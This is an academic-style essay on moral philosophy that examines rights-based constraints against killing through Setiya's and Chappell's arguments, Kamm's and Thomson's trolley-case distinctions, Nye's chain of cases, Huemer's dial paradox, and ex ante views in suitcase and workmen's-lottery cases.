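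The earlier proof that no single ranking forbids all three murders doesn't refute Setiya. In that proof, "Franz and Hans murder" is a single outcome. Setiya ranks killings partly by how they are connected, so he can distinguish two unconnected murders from a murder that Franz commits in an attempt to prevent others.

Portmore describes a view of this kind about promises. Applied to killing, it gives everyone the aim of minimizing killings committed to prevent other killings, and gives this aim priority over minimizing killings overall. But if Hans and Jens are about to kill in order to prevent further killings, Franz could reduce the number of preventive killings from two to one by killing Joe, so on this view he should. Setiya's general principle about what we should want still favours refusal, but a ranking that follows it must place Franz's killing below the two preventive killings it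 would stop. The only apparent reason for killings to keep getting worse in this way is that each would be wrong for the person who commits it.

Cox and Hammerton make a related criticism in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints*. They find it highly plausible that what an agent must do is linked to what other people should morally prefer her to do. But they think that an agent's agent-neutral reason in such a case derives from her agent-relative one. On this view, Franz's duty to Joe is the reason onlookers should hope he refuses, so what they should hope can't explain the constraint.

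There is a short argument that the preference itself is mistaken. *Debate with Truth-Teller Part 1*, an opening statement in a written debate about deontology, gives a version with one killing against two:

1. An onlooker should prefer one pointless killing to two pointless killings.
2. An onlooker should rank one killing that prevents two others no lower than one pointless killing.
3. Therefore, an onlooker should prefer one killing that prevents two others to two pointless killings.

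The conclusion follows if preferences are transitive, meaning that if you should prefer A to B and B to C, you should also prefer A to C. If Hans and Jens would be killing for no good reason, you should hope that Franz kills Joe.

Setiya has to reject the second step, and he defends doing so by looking at how events unfold. When Franz considers killing Joe, two other people, Jim and Susan, are already about to die unless somebody does something wrong. Setiya thinks that is as bad as their simply being about to die, and that Joe's death then makes things worse. A pointless killing with nobody else in danger starts from a better situation.

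Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, argues the point by imagining that Franz murders Joe for fun and, by chance, stops Hans and Jens from killing Jim and Susan. It would be absurd to think Franz would have done something worse if he had been trying to save Jim and Susan. Setiya could avoid this conclusion by treating both versions of Joe's murder as equally bad, since Jim and Susan were in the same danger in each. But then he must say that Joe's murder leaves us with a worse outcome because two other people were in danger, even though they are now safe.

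### Chappell's four outcomes

In *Preference and Prevention*, Chappell (2022) develops this worry into what he calls a new paradox of deontology. He argues that if we should want people to respect a constraint, we can't care as much as we should about whether an attempt to prevent killings succeeds.

Five murderers are each about to kill someone, and a person called Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person. The argument compares four outcomes. The last column shows how many people would die if there were only two murderers.

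| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Deaths | Deaths with two murderers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 | 2 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person and stops the others | 1 | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person but fails to stop the others | 6 | 3 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun | 6 | 3 |

*Debate with Truth-Teller Part 1* reproduces Chappell's argument. Chappell calls one outcome "vastly" preferable to another if the difference between them is greater than the difference made by one ordinary killing.

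1. If there is a constraint, Protagonist must not kill the one person. When an act is wrong and its alternative isn't, we should prefer the alternative. So Five Killings is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five.
2. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention, which contains everything objectionable about the successful attempt and five more murders.
3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings. The same people die, and it can't be worse that Protagonist was trying to save lives.
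4. By transitivity, Five Killings must be vastly preferable to Six Killings.
5. But Six Killings contains only one more ordinary killing than Five Killings, so it can't be vastly worse.

Suppose each ordinary killing has a badness of 1 and there are two murderers to stop. If Protagonist does nothing, the total badness is 2. If he kills a third person for fun, it is 3. The successful rescue must be worse than 2, because he shouldn't attempt it, and the failed rescue can't be worse than 3. The difference between success and failure is therefore less than 1, although two people's lives depend on it. With five murderers, the successful rescue must be worse than 5 and the failed one no worse than 6, so the difference is still less than 1.

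In the smaller case, the argument's second step assumes only that two further murders would make things worse than one would. Someone who thinks, as Taurek does, that the number of deaths doesn't matter could reject even that, but most rights theorists wouldn't want to.

### Which premise to reject

A defender of rights could try to reject the second step by saying that once Protagonist has killed someone, it makes little difference whether the five survive. Chappell regards this as severe disrespect to the five, and he is surely right, because the constraint against killing was justified by how extremely serious each killing is.

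Rejecting the third step is no more attractive, because it implies that Protagonist makes things worse by killing with good intentions than by killing for fun, even when the same six people die. A rights theorist could say that someone who kills to save others treats his victim as a resource, which the thrill-killer does not. Being treated as a resource may be a distinctive insult, but it is hard to believe that the victim, or anyone else, should prefer the thrill-killer.

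The most plausible claim to reject is that, whenever an act is wrong, everyone should prefer the alternative. Franz might have a special reason to prefer that he not kill Joe, which onlookers don't share. Suppose each killing has a badness of 1 in everyone's ranking, and a killing by Franz has a further badness of 2 in his ranking only.

| | Franz refuses | He kills Joe and saves two | He kills Joe and fails | He kills Joe for fun |
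| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Franz's ranking | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| An onlooker's ranking | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Franz should prefer to refuse, since 2 is less bad than 3. Yet success is better than failure by the full weight of two killings. Neither ranking contains a contradiction, because the step from refusing to killing Joe for fun adds a killing that Franz himself commits, which counts for more than one ordinary killing for him. Chappell's paradox therefore threatens Setiya's agent-neutral view much more than an agent-relative one.

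The problem is in the bottom row, where a decent onlooker should hope that Franz does something he must not do. Chappell thinks this deprives "wrong" of its authority, because if everybody else rightly wants Franz to kill Joe, it is unclear why Franz should care that it would be wrong. *Preferring to Act Wrongly*, a post that Philosophy News carried, allows that we may feel a wistful pull toward saving the greater number, as a dieter feels the pull of chocolate cake. But it argues that someone who prefers the cake all things considered must think that the diet matters less.

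The dieter is one person deciding between her own aims, though, while Franz and the onlooker are different people with different relations to Joe. What we hope someone will do often differs from what we think they should do. You can hope that your friend's opponent at chess makes a mistake, and agree that the opponent should try not to. That hope is partial, and the onlooker isn't supposed to take sides, so the comparison doesn't remove the oddity. But it does show that claiming everyone else should want Franz to do it is different from claiming he should do it. On Walen's account, we should expect this difference, because Joe's right not to be killed by Franz is a claim against Franz.

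Some rights theorists would rather speak only about duties, not preferences. Chappell replies that this doesn't solve the problem. A decent person should prefer some things, for example that lightning not strike a child, and if no plausible set of preferences fits a theory's claims about duty, then those claims can't all be true. A rights theorist might instead say that Joe's right and the two lives can't be compared, so there is nothing an onlooker should prefer overall. This avoids the contradiction, but Chappell objects that it turns the constraint into a dilemma, because if nothing settles whether the right matters more than the lives, it is hard to see why Franz definitely ought to respect it.

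If onlookers may hope for the killing, we must also ask whether they may prevent it. *Debate with Truth-Teller Part 1* argues that believers in constraints have no good explanation of why anyone should stop Franz. One of its reasons, that stopping him would cause two murders, is weak, because Hans and Jens would commit those murders, and protecting Joe from a killer is not the same as killing Jim and Susan.

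Walen's distinction makes the question harder, however. Joe has a claim against Franz not to be killed, but his claim to an onlooker's protection is a claim to aid. Jim and Susan also need the onlooker's aid, which here means leaving Franz alone. If all three have only this weaker kind of claim on the onlooker, and numbers count when claims are otherwise equal, the onlooker should let Franz go ahead. Many people would still expect a police officer who saw Franz raise a gun to stop him. This may be partly because real officers hardly ever know that a murder would save two lives. If the officer did know, a rights theorist who wanted him to protect Joe would need a duty to prevent rights violations that doesn't depend only on the number prevented.

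## Why may the trolley be turned onto one person but nobody pushed in front of it?

If Joe's right not to be killed makes it wrong for Franz to kill him to prevent two killings, the same right should make it wrong to turn the trolley onto the man on the side track. He hasn't waived that right, yet most people would turn the trolley onto him. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (Nye, 2014) cites research by John Mikhail in which 90 percent of a diverse group said it is permissible to turn the trolley, and 92 percent said it is wrong to take a healthy person's organs.

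A rights theorist who agrees with both majorities has to find a difference that weakens the right in one case but not in the other, and then apply it consistently. (Most of the examples below have five people to save, as their inventors intended, but two would usually do.)

### Killing and letting die

The distinction between killing and letting die doesn't separate these cases, as Thomson pointed out when she introduced the bystander. If claims against being killed are much stronger than claims to be saved, the bystander shouldn't turn the trolley, just as the surgeon shouldn't operate.

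The distinction between killing and letting die also doesn't explain why a driver may steer onto the side track but may not topple a man from a bridge. Kamm concludes that whether a killing is permissible usually depends on how the agent kills, not on which agent does it. The people whose lives are at stake stand in the same relation to one another whether the driver or the bystander turns the trolley. If a bystander may not put the one man in that position to avoid letting five people die, it isn't clear why a driver may put him there to avoid killing them.

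### Killing as a means

The doctrine of double effect distinguishes intended deaths from merely foreseen ones. Even a foreseen death is permissible only if the good is proportionate to the harm. *The badness of non-intentional harming* (Pruss, 2025) gives an example that suggests why the doctrine needs this condition. Alice is driving a trolley with one stranger on the track ahead and one on a side track, and she turns because the side track gets her to her destination three minutes sooner. She doesn't intend to kill anyone, but she seems to have done something wrong. One explanation is that three minutes is far too small a gain.

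Double effect seems to fit the famous cases, because only the push relies on the trolley hitting somebody. But the pusher doesn't need the man to die, since the plan would also work if the man stopped the trolley and walked away. Warren Quinn therefore revised the doctrine so that, as Nye explains it, a harm is harder to justify if you intend to involve the victim in something you know will harm him. The pusher intends the trolley to hit the man, so the revised doctrine covers the push.

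Whether the simpler ban on killing as a means applies depends only on the victim's part in the rescue, not on the agent's intentions. Leaving intentions out seems an improvement. Kamm imagines a driver who turns the trolley away from five people only because his enemy is on the other track. She thinks he may turn it even though he intends his enemy's death. A rights theorist has a further reason to leave intentions out, since a man's claim to his own life doesn't seem to depend on what the driver thinks of him.

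But the ban permits too much. It does not forbid making the gas in Foot's hospital case, because the sixth patient's death helps nobody. It may also forbid too much, as Thomson's Loop case is meant to show. In Loop, the side track curves round and rejoins the main line, so the trolley would come back and kill the five from the other direction if hitting a man on the loop did not stop it. Turning the trolley therefore saves the five only because it hits him. Thomson thought that if a bystander may turn the trolley onto an ordinary side track, adding a stretch of rail can't make turning it wrong. If she is right, it is sometimes permissible to kill someone as a means.

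A defender of the ban can reply that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong. The rails behind the man determine whether the bystander needs him to be there, even if it sounds silly to let his life depend on where they lead. If he stepped off the loop, turning the trolley would achieve nothing. In that respect he is more like the man on the footbridge than the workman on an ordinary side track.

Kamm instead separates acting *because* something will happen from acting *in order that* it happen. The bystander turns the trolley to remove the danger that the five already face. Turning it creates a new danger, that the trolley will come back towards them, but hitting the man will stop it. The bystander wouldn't turn the trolley unless it was going to hit him, but does nothing extra to make it hit him. On this view, it would be wrong to give the trolley a further push just to make it reach him, if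 the push wasn't needed to get it away from the five. The distinction makes sense as a description of the bystander's reasons, but it is less clear why it should affect the man's right, because he dies either way and the five survive only because the trolley hits him.

### Redirecting a threat or creating one

Thomson once suggested that the bystander only reduces the harm done by something that will do harm anyway. The surgeon's knife and the hospital gas are new dangers, while the trolley was going to kill people whatever the bystander did. This reasoning permits turning the trolley in Loop as well as in the ordinary side-track case.

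Kamm tests the distinction between old and new dangers with two cases. In one, five people are sitting on a large turntable in the path of a trolley that nobody can divert. A bystander can turn the table and carry them to safety, but their arrival will start a rockslide that kills someone else. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the table, even though the rocks were no danger to anyone before. In the other, a bystander can knock the trolley off course by sending a second trolley into it, but the second trolley will run someone over on the way. Sending the second trolley seems wrong. Both bystanders create a new danger, so the distinction doesn't explain why the cases differ.

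Rights theorists face a question here even if they disagree with her about the turntable. The man on the side track was in no danger until the bystander acted, and it would be little comfort to him that the trolley had been about to kill somebody else.

### How the harm is connected to the good

Kamm's own proposal depends on an unusual point about causes. When the trolley turns away from the five and nothing else threatens them, their being out of danger consists in the trolley's moving away and isn't a later effect of it. Kamm calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of that movement. But the second trolley has to cause the first one to move before anybody is safe.

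Her *principle of permissible harm* says roughly the following:

1. You may cause a lesser harm if the greater good, or a part of it, is what leads to the harm. On the turntable, the five people's being safe starts the rockslide.
2. You may cause it if it comes from a means that has the greater good, or a part of it, as its flip side. The trolley's turning away is a means of this kind.
3. You may not cause it if it comes directly from something that merely causes the greater good, such as the gas or the second trolley.
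4. You may not cause it if the harm is itself a mere means to the good and you bring it about by mere means, as on the footbridge.

The word "directly" matters because Kamm thinks the doctor could use the gas if it were harmless but changed the air currents, so that germs already in the building drifted to the sixth patient.

The principle also separates Loop from a similar case. Suppose a trolley and a tractor are both heading for the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will hit a man whose body will stop the tractor. In Loop, turning the trolley frees the five from every danger they faced before the bystander acted, and hitting the man only keeps them free. In the tractor case, the tractor still threatens them after the trolley has turned, and they will be saved only if the trolley hits the man. Kamm is inclined to think this could make turning the trolley wrong.

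| Case | Kamm's verdict | Is the death only a side effect? | Does a threat turned away from the five kill the victim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary side track | Permissible | Yes | Yes |
| Footbridge | Wrong | No | No |
| Hospital gas | Wrong | Yes | No |
| Second trolley | Wrong | Yes | No |
| Turntable and rockslide | Permissible | Yes | No |
| Loop | Permissible | No | Yes |
| Tractor | Perhaps wrong | No | Yes |

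The gas and turntable cases have the same answers in the last two columns but different verdicts. The same seems to be true of the Loop and tractor cases. So no combination of the two simpler distinctions could reproduce all of Kamm's judgements, which is why her principle is so complicated.

She admits that the principle still isn't right. In a variant of the tractor case, the trolley presses a switch as it turns, which stops the tractor, and the trolley kills a man on the side track only as a side effect. Turning it now seems permissible. But turning the trolley away doesn't by itself make the five safe, because the tractor is still coming, so their rescue isn't the flip side of its turning. The principle would need another clause, and probably more after that.

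Kamm hopes that something deeper explains these differences, and suggests that permissible killings *substitute* one person for others as the victim, while impermissible ones *subordinate* him to them, for instance by using him or by treating the second trolley's usefulness as more important than his life. Nye objects that these labels sound relevant but describe differences that don't matter. He also doubts the point about flip sides, because the benefit to the five is the years they go on to live, and a trolley's changing direction can't be the same thing as those years. Kamm concedes that the flip side is strictly only the first instant when they are out of danger, but regards that instant as part of the life they will have.

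A trolley driver is about to kill five people. He can turn the trolley onto a bridge, where it will topple two people to their deaths, or press a switch that drops one man in front of it. Someone who only counts killings will tell him to drop the one man, but on Kamm's view it could be permissible to kill the two and impermissible to kill the one.

### Thomson's change of mind

By 2008 Thomson thought that a bystander may neither turn the trolley nor push the man, so there was no difference in permissibility to explain. In her argument, the bystander can do nothing and let five people die, throw the switch to the right and kill a workman, or, as an added option, throw it to the left and kill himself.

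1. If you want to do a good deed and could pay for it yourself, you may not make somebody else pay instead. You may not steal from others in order to give to Oxfam.
2. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself.
3. Nobody has to give up his life to save five strangers, so the bystander may let them die.
4. In the ordinary case he can't turn the trolley onto himself. But if he wouldn't pay that price when he could, he can't decently make the workman pay it.

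Thomson argues that even a bystander who would gladly give his own life may not turn the trolley onto the workman, who needn't be a hero and hasn't agreed to die. She thinks the driver may turn it, because otherwise he will unjustly kill five people. She suspects that people approve of the bystander turning it only because moving a switch seems a less drastic assault than pushing someone.

Kamm rejects the principle about costs. A government may draft people who would not and need not volunteer. If you have a spare life preserver, you may throw it to five drowning people and let one other person drown, though you wouldn't have to give them the one keeping you afloat. Permission to turn the trolley also doesn't oblige the workman to sacrifice himself, and Kamm thinks that he may send it back if he can.

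Thomson could reply that someone who throws the life preserver to the five only lets the one die. But her argument would then depend on the difference between killing and letting die, not on the bystander's unwillingness to sacrifice himself. Nye makes a similar criticism, though he sympathizes with her conclusion. The comparison with theft is persuasive because stealing inflicts a loss, but people who think the bystander may turn the trolley already deny that the constraint on inflicting losses applies to turning it. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that her later view is mistaken.

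Kamm thinks there is a better argument for Thomson's conclusion. A trolley is heading for eight people, and a bystander can turn it either onto one person or onto a life-support machine he owns, which is keeping five others alive. He has no duty to keep the machine running. Kamm believes he should turn the trolley onto the machine, letting five die rather than killing one. This raises the question of why he may kill one rather than let five die in the ordinary case.

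Her answer is that the five on the machine have no right to his help and so no complaint if it stops, whereas people on a track do have a complaint if a trolley runs them down. This should appeal to rights theorists because it explains the permission to turn the trolley by the claims of the people on the track, but those people have the same complaint when the only way to save them is to push a man off a footbridge.

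### Eleven small changes

Nye argues that nobody will ever find the line between turning a trolley onto one child and killing that child for organs, because a chain of trivial changes connects the two cases. The chain begins with a bystander who turns a trolley away from five children and onto a child called Bugsy, and it ends with a surgeon who takes Bugsy's organs. In every case along the chain, the five live and Bugsy dies.

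1. The switch moves a piece of track. The first trolley now swerves away harmlessly, but the piece connects a second trolley to Bugsy's track.
2. The switch moves two different pieces of track instead of one.
3. The second trolley is standing still until the switch starts it.
4. A missile threatens the five. A button drops bombs on it from the front of a plane, but also drops bombs from the rear onto Bugsy's house, where vibrations set off chemicals that kill him.
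5. The rear bombs crush Bugsy themselves.
6. One large bomb destroys the missile and kills Bugsy.
7. An explosion over a hospital makes the crew about to launch the missile surrender, because they wrongly believe that a child they care about is inside. Bugsy is inside.
8. The child they care about is Bugsy, and they know where he is.
9. They surrender only when they see Bugsy's dead body.
10. A device will disable the missile if Bugsy's organs are gone, so the agent shoots them to pieces.
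11. The agent removes the organs and transplants them into the five.

The proposed distinctions put the change from permissible to wrong at different steps in this chain. If it matters whether a threat is old or new, the killing should become wrong at step 1 or 2. Kamm's principle seems to put the change at step 2 or 5, Quinn's version of double effect puts it at step 8, and more traditional versions put it at step 9.

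Nye's test is a choice between killing one and killing two. Suppose a constraint forbids the killing after a given change to the case but not before it. Then an agent who can save the five either by killing two children in the permitted way or by killing only Bugsy in the forbidden way should kill the two. At step 1, he would have to turn a trolley onto Freddy and Suzy because Bugsy would have died under a different trolley, a reason it is hard to imagine giving Suzy's parents.

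The test would prove little if every moral distinction failed it, so Nye tries it on the distinction between killing and letting die. Two groups of children, one of five and one of two, are about to suffer organ failure. You have drugs that would prevent it, but you can't reach both groups in time. You could save the five and let the two die, or save the two and then cut up Bugsy to save the five. Only one child dies if you cut up Bugsy, but the fact that you would be killing him seems a perfectly good reason not to do it.

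Even if no single change matters much, at least one must account for at least an eleventh of the difference that all eleven make together. Nye thinks none of them would justify exposing one more child to a 1 in 11 risk of death, or taking seven of the 77 years she has left. He also denies that his argument is like the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, because eleven steps are too few and they don't lie along a single scale.

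Believers in the means principle could resist the argument at step 8. Many of them would turn a trolley onto two people rather than push one man in front of it, so they already accept killing two rather than one in some cases. But the pair of cases at step 8 is awkward for them. Suppose the agent is about to set off the explosion over the hospital, knowing that it will kill Bugsy, when he hears that the crew has learned which child is inside. It would be strange to call off the attack for that reason. Quinn would say that the agent is now using Bugsy. Nye replies that "he was just using me" is a complaint about being deceived, and a bizarre understatement if the person has killed you.

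They might answer that the attack already looked wrong at step 7, or even at step 4, when bombs began to fall on a child's house. That seems to be how the cases strike people, but they would then have to give up step 8 as the point where killing becomes wrong and move the line toward the early steps, where the changes are hardest to take seriously.

The argument doesn't settle which end of the chain to revise. A consequentialist can conclude that the surgeon may operate. Nye would rather forbid the bystander to turn the trolley, except to prevent a vastly greater harm than five deaths. He suggests that a benefit is a weaker reason to act when it comes at another person's expense, and the five would live at Bugsy's expense whether the bystander turned the trolley or the surgeon operated. Critics say that this gives too much weight to where the trolley happened to be heading, since the bystander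 would have been allowed to let it run if it had been heading for Bugsy. Nye answers that its direction matters only because it determines whether the bystander makes somebody worse off.

A rights theory that follows Nye or the later Thomson treats the bystander and the surgeon alike. Its drawbacks are that it forbids the bystander to turn the trolley, a verdict that nine people in ten reject, and that it implies a stricter view of any war that foreseeably kills civilians.

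### Two wrong acts that help everyone

Another problem arises no matter where a theory draws its line. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) raises it against the modest claim that at least one way of harming people is wrong even when it would bring others a greater benefit of a comparable kind.

Mary works in a prison where two prisoners, A and B, are each strapped to a machine that tortures them with electric current. She can't stop the torture, but there are two dials. The first adds one unit to A's pain and takes two units from B's. The second adds one unit to B's pain and takes two from A's. If both start at a pain level of 3, the dials have these effects:

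| | A's pain | B's pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

Huemer's argument runs as follows:

1. If it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that you do the first, then it is wrong to do both.
2. If there is a constraint, it is wrong to turn the first dial, because that tortures A more for B's benefit.
3. It is also wrong to turn the second dial after the first, because that tortures B more for A's benefit.
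4. So it is wrong to turn both dials.
5. But turning both is not wrong, because it leaves both prisoners better off.
6. So there is no constraint.

If a single dial would reduce each prisoner's pain by one unit, Mary could surely turn it. Huemer thinks it can't matter whether we count what she does as one action or two.

Some rights theorists would appeal to consent. A could agree to the first dial on condition that Mary also turns the second, and B could agree to the second on condition that she also turns the first. But nobody has a right to torture either of them, and Huemer points out that each might reasonably refuse to consent to any increase. Mary would then have to leave them both at 3, though both would rather be at 2.

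Another reply is that a harm doesn't violate a right if it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit everyone. Huemer answers with a case in which Mary finds A at 4 and B at 1 and can't remember whether she or another guard turned the first dial. It seems absurd that she should have to find out before turning the second. So if she may not turn the second dial when another guard turned the first, she also may not turn it when she turned the first herself.

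Rights theorists do better to question whether it is wrong for Mary to turn the first dial when she is going to turn the second as well. Huemer himself describes a bomb that explodes if someone cuts either of two wires alone, but not if he cuts both together. If Mary turns both dials at the same moment, neither prisoner's pain ever rises, and it is hard to say whom she has wronged. This reply is weaker if she pauses between the two turns. B's pain is then at 1, and his complaint about its going back up to 2 doesn't seem to depend on who lowered it. A theorist who thinks Mary may continue has to say that her plan as a whole affects what she may do to B now.

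Consequentialists don't face this difficulty, since each turn of a dial lowers the total pain by one unit. Huemer admits that their solution has uncomfortable implications for the surgeon case.

### Are such cases evidence?

Much of this dispute depends on people's reactions to imagined trolley cases that they will never face. Guy Crain criticized reliance on such reactions in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* (*Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, 2023). *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2025) replies that Crain misunderstands what the cases are for.

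Crain objects that trolley cases are unlike real decisions, which involve uncertainty and past experience and seldom come with a fixed list of options. Stoner and Swartwood answer that a trolley case is meant to test a belief, which people may then use in making decisions, and not to model a decision itself. Similarly, a doctor can use the results of a drug trial even though the trial doesn't resemble a conversation with a patient.

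Crain also thinks that cases about violent death are useless for everyday ethics. Stoner and Swartwood compare them with a puzzle about a game show. You pick one of three doors, and the host opens another that has nothing behind it and offers to let you switch to the remaining door. Most people don't see the advantage of switching, but it would be obvious if there were a hundred doors and he opened 98 empty ones. The extreme version helps people understand the ordinary one.

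His third worry is that readers fill in an anonymous agent's details with Western, educated and wealthy assumptions. Stoner and Swartwood doubt this, but say it wouldn't matter much if it were true. Whoever you picture as the surgeon, you still judge that it would be wrong in that case to kill one person to save five.

They accept that people misuse such cases. An imaginary ticking-bomb case may show that hardly anyone thinks torture is wrong in every possible situation, but it doesn't follow that real governments should have the option of torturing people.

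This is a good defence of using a case as a counterexample. The surgeon case refutes the belief that one may always kill one person to save five, provided that our judgement about it survives reflection, as Stoner and Swartwood require. Establishing a distinction between cases takes more. Nye points out that someone can always devise a theory to fit a set of judgements, even a racist's, so the difference the theory relies on must also look important when stated plainly. The ban on killing as a means meets that standard better than Kamm's principle does. Being used may be a small complaint next to being killed, but people do make it. It is harder to imagine a man on the track caring whether the trolley's turning toward him caused the other people's safety or constituted it.

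## Does it matter that nobody knows who will die?

A workman on a side track has good reason to object when someone turns a trolley toward him. But before he knew which track he would be working on, he might have been glad to learn that someone would turn it. If a right not to be killed exists to stop others from sacrificing you for their benefit, it isn't obvious that the right forbids a killing that everyone involved, including the victim, had reason to want beforehand.

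In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2022) tests whether this ignorance matters with two cases in which killing one person would save two others. In Opaque Footbridge, three people called A, B and C are shut in suitcases. Two of the suitcases are on a track in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. Somebody has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is in which. You can push a lever that topples the upper suitcase onto the track, where it will stop the trolley before it reaches the other two. Transparent Footbridge is the same except that everyone knows who is in which suitcase.

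In the opaque case, each of the three people is equally likely to be the one on the footbridge.

| Who is on the footbridge | If you don't push | If you push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B and C die | A dies |
| B | A and C die | B dies |
| C | A and B die | C dies |

A dies in two of the three rows if you don't push and in one if you do. The same goes for B and C, so pushing cuts each person's chance of death from two thirds to one third. In the transparent case, if A is on the footbridge, pushing makes A's death certain and saves B and C. Kowalczyk doubts that dying from being used to stop a train is worse than dying under one by accident. Even if it is slightly worse, few people would double their chance of death to avoid it.

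### Five positions

An *ex ante* judgment of an option is based on people's chances before anyone knows who will die, while an *ex post* judgment is based on what actually happens to each person. Under the Ex-Ante Pareto principle, you should choose the option that gives everyone the best prospects, if there is one. In the opaque case, that option is pushing. In the transparent case, no option gives everyone the best prospects, so the principle doesn't apply.

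Kowalczyk compares five positions.

| Position | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissivism | Must push | Must push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Must push | Must not push |
| Ex-post deontology | Must not push | Must not push |
| Hare's view | Must push | May push |
| Setiya's view | May push | Must not push |

Kowalczyk calls any view without constraints "permissivism". This includes forms of consequentialism that count deaths, as well as views like Scheffler's, on which people may sometimes do less than what is best. Without a constraint, nothing counts against saving two people when one other person dies as a result, whether or not you know who they are.

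Ex-ante deontologists keep the constraint on killing but lift it when killing would improve everyone's prospects. They can appeal to Nozick, who defended constraints by arguing that a person we sacrifice gets no greater good in return. When nobody knows who is on the footbridge, pushing gives each of the three people a better chance of living. That chance doesn't fully compensate the person who dies, who gets nothing from having had it. But you can truthfully tell each of them that you did what was best for them, given what anyone knew.

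Ex-post deontologists reply that the suitcase on the footbridge already contains a particular person with a right not to be killed. He hasn't waived that right, and he will be killed as a means of saving the others even though you don't know who he is. This is the simplest position for a rights theorist, because people have rights whether or not anyone can identify them. But if you spare him out of respect, you refuse to do what he too, knowing only what you know, would want you to do.

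Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that you should go ahead and do what is expectedly best for everybody. In his version there are five people on the track, so pushing gives everyone a five in six chance of survival instead of one in six. Crummett and Swenson, in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, set out his three arguments. The one he stresses breaks the push up into acts that each affect one person. Another is that a rational person who willingly refrains must prefer outcomes in which everybody is worse off to outcomes in which everybody is better off, which would be indecent. (A rights theorist can answer that refusing to kill someone is not the same as preferring the result.)

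His remaining argument is that everybody involved would presumably consent. *Informed Consent and the Suitcase Trolley Problem* describes a version in which you can phone the people in the suitcases, explain the situation and ask each of them whether to push. None of them knows where they are, so each has reason to say yes. The article objects that this consent is not informed. That standard seems too demanding, because a patient can validly consent to a risky operation without knowing whether it will kill her, as long as she knows the odds. The comparison would be weaker if the surgeon had a sealed list of the patients who would die.

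When you know who is where, Hare thinks you may push but don't have to. His explanation is similar to his example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, which you can't rank unless they are in identical boxes. The more you know about the lives at stake, the harder it is to weigh them, until your reasons for pushing are neither stronger than, weaker than, nor equal to your reasons for refusing. You then need a tie-breaker, and Hare considers a policy of not intervening as good as any. A constraint that only breaks ties is far weaker than most deontologists want.

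Setiya (2020), in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, agrees that ignorance of who will die affects the ethics of killing, but defends nearly the opposite verdicts. According to Kowalczyk, Setiya argues that if you had to push in the opaque case, you would also have to push in the transparent one. Setiya is sure that you must not push in the transparent case, so he concludes that you don't have to push in the opaque one. He still thinks you may, because it is hard to balance people's interest in survival against their autonomy. He adds that it is easier to justify intervening for someone's own good when they are a relative or close friend. Kowalczyk objects that the verdict on the opaque case wouldn't change if the suitcases held children too young to have autonomy, or your own family.

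### The workmen's lottery

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) used people's earlier prospects to explain why a bystander may turn a trolley away from five workmen and onto one. She thought that whether the bystander may do this depends on how the six people came to be on the tracks. By then she had given up her 1985 solution, but she hadn't yet concluded that the bystander must let the trolley run.

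Suppose the five people in the trolley's path are thrill-seekers who climbed a fence and are betting on whether a driver could stop in time. The one person on the other track is a gardener, whom the trolley company has assured that the track is not in use. Thomson thought it plain that the bystander must not turn the trolley onto the gardener. But if all six are workmen whose places the company assigned by lot that day, she thought the bystander may turn it.

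Early in the morning, before the company holds the lottery, each of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if the bystander will turn the trolley, and a one in six chance if he won't. By noon, the men working alone know they would be safer if nobody turned trolleys. By three o'clock the trolley is coming, and the man on the side track will certainly die if the bystander turns it.

Thomson therefore had to explain why the morning should count and not the afternoon. She answered that everyone benefited in the morning from the fact that the bystander would turn the trolley even though one man would object by then. If the bystander were going to turn it only with that man's agreement, hardly anybody's chances would improve. She compared this with permission to shout "Boo". Someone who may shout only because he is alone in the woods loses that permission when he walks into a church, but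 someone who may shout even in church keeps it. By three o'clock, the only change is that everyone has learned who the unlucky man is.

The comparison shows that if the bystander ever had the permission, he would keep it. A critic can deny that he had it, since the workmen never agreed to anything. Thomson replied that neither their consent nor the fact that they would have consented contributes to the justification. If a man would agree to let you slit his throat because he has the mad idea that he killed Cock Robin, his willingness doesn't make it permissible. But if a fallen tree has crushed David's leg and he is unconscious, you may cut the leg off to save his life, even if he would be too distraught to agree on waking. This is permissible because the operation is good for him. If he were a committed Christian Scientist, it might not be, and then operating would be impermissible. Thomson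 likewise suspected that talk of agreement adds nothing to Scanlon's theory, since whatever makes a principle unreasonable to reject also justifies it.

Thomson's exception to the ban on killing therefore applies when the person who will die and the people who will live belong to a group whose members all stood to gain from the killing beforehand, and the only change since then is that everyone now knows who will die. The exception doesn't depend on the numbers being five and one, so it covers Opaque Footbridge. It does not cover Transparent Footbridge if pushing was never in everyone's interest. The exception also leaves the man's right intact. At three o'clock his claim is as strong as it would be if nobody were on the main line, but the bystander may infringe it.

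Not knowing who will die matters only if chance really decides who it will be. If some workmen always work alone and the rest always work in groups of five, those who work alone have good reason to object in advance to a policy of killing one to save five. Thomson thought that healthy people are in a similar position when a surgeon could use their organs to save others. They already know that they are healthy, and how people live affects their health, so there is no time at which everyone would gain from a policy of cutting up healthy people. People also care about how they die, and she thought it markedly worse to be grabbed off the street for your organs than to die after a long illness.

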